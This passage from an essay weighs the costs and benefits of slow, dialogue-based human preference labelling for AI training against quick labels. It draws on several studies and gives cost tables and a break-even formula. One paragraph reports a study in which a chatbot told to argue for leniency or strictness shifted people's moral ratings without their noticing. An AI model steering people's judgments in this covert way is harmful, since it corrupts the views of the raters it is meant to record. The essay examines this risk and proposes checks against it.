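In both studies, the model did better with the dialogue than with written explanations alone. But nine people is a very small sample. The 12-point gain in the driverless car study amounts to two or three more cases right out of 20 for each person, and the confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 points. The farming result is more certain, with a gain of 9 points and an interval of 5 to 13. All the participants came from one university, and the language model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old.

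The last two rows give mixed evidence for dialogue. In the driverless car study, 30 labels took a participant about seven minutes and predicted her choices much better than an 18-minute conversation did. Most participants wanted to minimise deaths and cared about traffic rules, so a simple network could learn the pattern, even from other people's labels. In the farming game, people meant different things by "respectful". One looked only at whether the character stayed in its own area, while three others each used seven features. There the dialogue predicted people's judgments better than 30 labels did, and pooling everyone's labels did no better than chance.

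Neither study tests whether reflection improves the labels. Participants labeled only after the dialogue, so nobody knows what they would have chosen without it. Only one of the nine people in the driverless car study went back to the first step because their view had changed, compared with seven of the 21 in the farming study. In interviews, though, several people said the system's suggestions had led them to rethink what respect meant.

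The added time per label also depends on how many labels follow each conversation. The dialogue more than doubled the time per label because the cases were simple pictures or grids, which are quick to label. If a rater needs three minutes to compare two long answers, an 18-minute dialogue before 50 such comparisons adds only about 12% to the total time. That would be worthwhile if one conversation about secrets between partners helped with all 50 comparisons, but this hasn't been tested.

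### Interviews about values

An earlier paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024), proposes collecting values instead of labels. In its study, 500 Americans each chose one of three questions to a chatbot, such as how a parent should deal with a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. GPT-4 then asked what they would pay attention to in answering it. If someone offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan was meant to protect. It then turned the conversation into a short "values card", which the participant could edit.

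Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser ("yes", "no" or "not sure"). Where most participants agreed, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting *moral graph* has 85 values and 100 links. A value ranks higher in it if people consider that value wiser than other well-ranked values.

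The process took about 15 minutes and used 35,000 tokens per person. At $15 an hour, paying 500 people would cost $1,875, and the process would use 17.5 million tokens. Afterwards, 89% of participants agreed that their value's position in the graph was fair. That figure measures satisfaction, though, and GPT-4 had written both the cards and the stories.

A moral graph doesn't entirely replace preference labels, because a person or a model still has to judge which answer fits the highest-ranked values. In 2024, the researchers didn't know whether users would prefer a model trained this way. Klingefjord raised $5,550 for a follow-up project, described in *Wise AI*, to fine-tune an open model. The funding site lists the grant as complete, but that doesn't establish that the training worked.

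### Group deliberation

Discussion can give raters facts and viewpoints they would lack alone. In a group of four, for example, one person may have hidden a debt and another may have discovered a hidden one. Some of Hashimoto's students changed their verdicts after discussing the trolley case, though the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the discussion.

If four raters discuss three comparisons in an hour, they produce 12 labels for $60, or $5 each, before the developer pays a moderator. These labels also contain less information than independent ones. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between members' answers, the design effect is 2.5, so four labels are worth 1.6 independent ones, and the equivalent of one independent label costs $12.50.

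Raters can also exchange arguments without meeting, which is cheaper. Participants in the moral graph study never spoke to each other, but 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

### Invented reasons, steering and conformity

Wu's participants often defended answers they hadn't chosen, so a rater's stated reason may have played no part in her choice. The reason might still be useful if it predicts what she does next. Blair and colleagues' model, which relied on what participants had said, predicted about two thirds of their later choices. But those choices came after the dialogue, and participants may have been following a rule they had just made up. Even so, if a rater adopts a rule on reflection and sticks to it, a developer may have more use for the rule than for the true cause of her first reaction.

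An AI interviewer could also sway the annotator's judgment. Teng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue for leniency when a participant had rated an act very immoral, and for strictness when the rating was low. For acts where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they probably didn't notice its influence. Some of the shift could be regression to the mean, since extreme ratings tend to become less extreme on a second try, and the neutral condition mixed high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out.

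A chatbot that only asks questions will probably influence raters less than one told to persuade them. But an interviewer that suggests overlooked considerations, as in the farming study, can still steer raters through which ones it mentions. A developer can check for this by randomly assigning raters to two interviewers, one that mentions the wife's interests first and one that mentions the husband's privacy first. If the two groups' labels then differ, the order of the suggestions has influenced them. Raters should also be able to correct the AI's account of their views. In *AI and My Values* (2026), researchers showed people an AI's picture of their values in 90-minute interviews and, where it differed from their own, asked whether the AI was wrong or had found a blind spot.

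Raters in a group may also go along with a confident colleague. The usual safeguard is a private vote before and after the discussion. A third private vote a week later would help further. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which conformity effects typically faded within about three days, so an opinion that lasts longer is less likely to be just politeness.

### Who drops out of slower work

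Long written tasks favour people who write easily and have time to spare. *Label from Somewhere* recruited fluent English speakers and still had to exclude two people who answered in Spanish. Some participants found it painful to revisit childhood memories or awkward to discuss their own privileges. If people who have been in debt find the credit card question too painful to answer, slower labelling could lose the raters who understand it best.

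Paying for all the time worked partly helps with this. Raters could also speak instead of typing, as participants did in the Hong Kong study, and decline personal questions without losing pay. Anonymity made one interviewee much more comfortable sharing personal memories. These measures don't guarantee a balanced pool, so a developer should compare the first quick answers of people who finish with those of people who drop out. If the two groups differ, some of the apparent effect of reflection comes from a change in who answers.

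### What a fixed sum buys

Suppose a quick label takes two minutes and costs 50 cents, while a slow one takes eight minutes and costs $2. On questions about money secrets between partners, 65% of raters choose A in a hurry and 60% would choose it after reflection. The table shows how far each kind of label would typically be from the 60% (the root-mean-square error) if the slow method fully succeeds.

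| Budget for this type of question | Quick labels | Typical error | Slow labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 40 | 9.0 points | 10 | 15.5 points |
| $100 | 200 | 6.0 points | 50 | 6.9 points |
| $1,000 | 2,000 | 5.1 points | 500 | 2.2 points |

On a small budget, quick labels are the better choice because ten slow ones are too few to estimate the share reliably. With $1,000, the quick labels have almost no random error but still have a five-point bias, so slow labels are much more accurate.

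More generally, let $g$ be the distance between the quick and considered shares, $p$ the share choosing A, $N$ the number of quick labels the budget would buy, and $k$ the price of a slow label relative to a quick one. Slow labels are better when

$$g^2 > \frac{p(1-p)(k-1)}{N}$$

This calculation assumes $p(1-p)$ is the same for both kinds of label, which is close enough here. With $k = 4$ and $p(1-p) = 0.24$, the distance has to exceed about 13 points for a budget of $20, 6 points for $100 and 2 points for $1,000.

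The slow method may also close only part of the gap. If it closes half, the threshold for $100 rises from 6 points to about 7, and if it closes a tenth, to almost 14. If it closes none, the extra money is wasted. This is a risk because simply telling people to reflect has often changed little.

Quick labels are a better buy when one answer is plainly worse, when raters have time to read both answers, or when the developer can afford only a few dozen labels for a type of question. Slow labels are worth paying for when answers are long, opinion is split almost evenly, and the developer would otherwise buy thousands of quick labels. Dialogue seems most promising where people use the same moral word to mean different things.

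A developer can run a pilot to estimate how far the slow method shifts moral judgments. Having 200 raters each judge one comparison quickly, then again a week later by the slow method, would cost $500 in labels. If a fifth of the raters change their answers, the pilot measures the shift to within about 6 percentage points either way. That would probably reveal a ten-point shift but could easily miss a two-point one, so a pilot of this size makes sense only for a developer that plans to spend much more than $500 on such questions.
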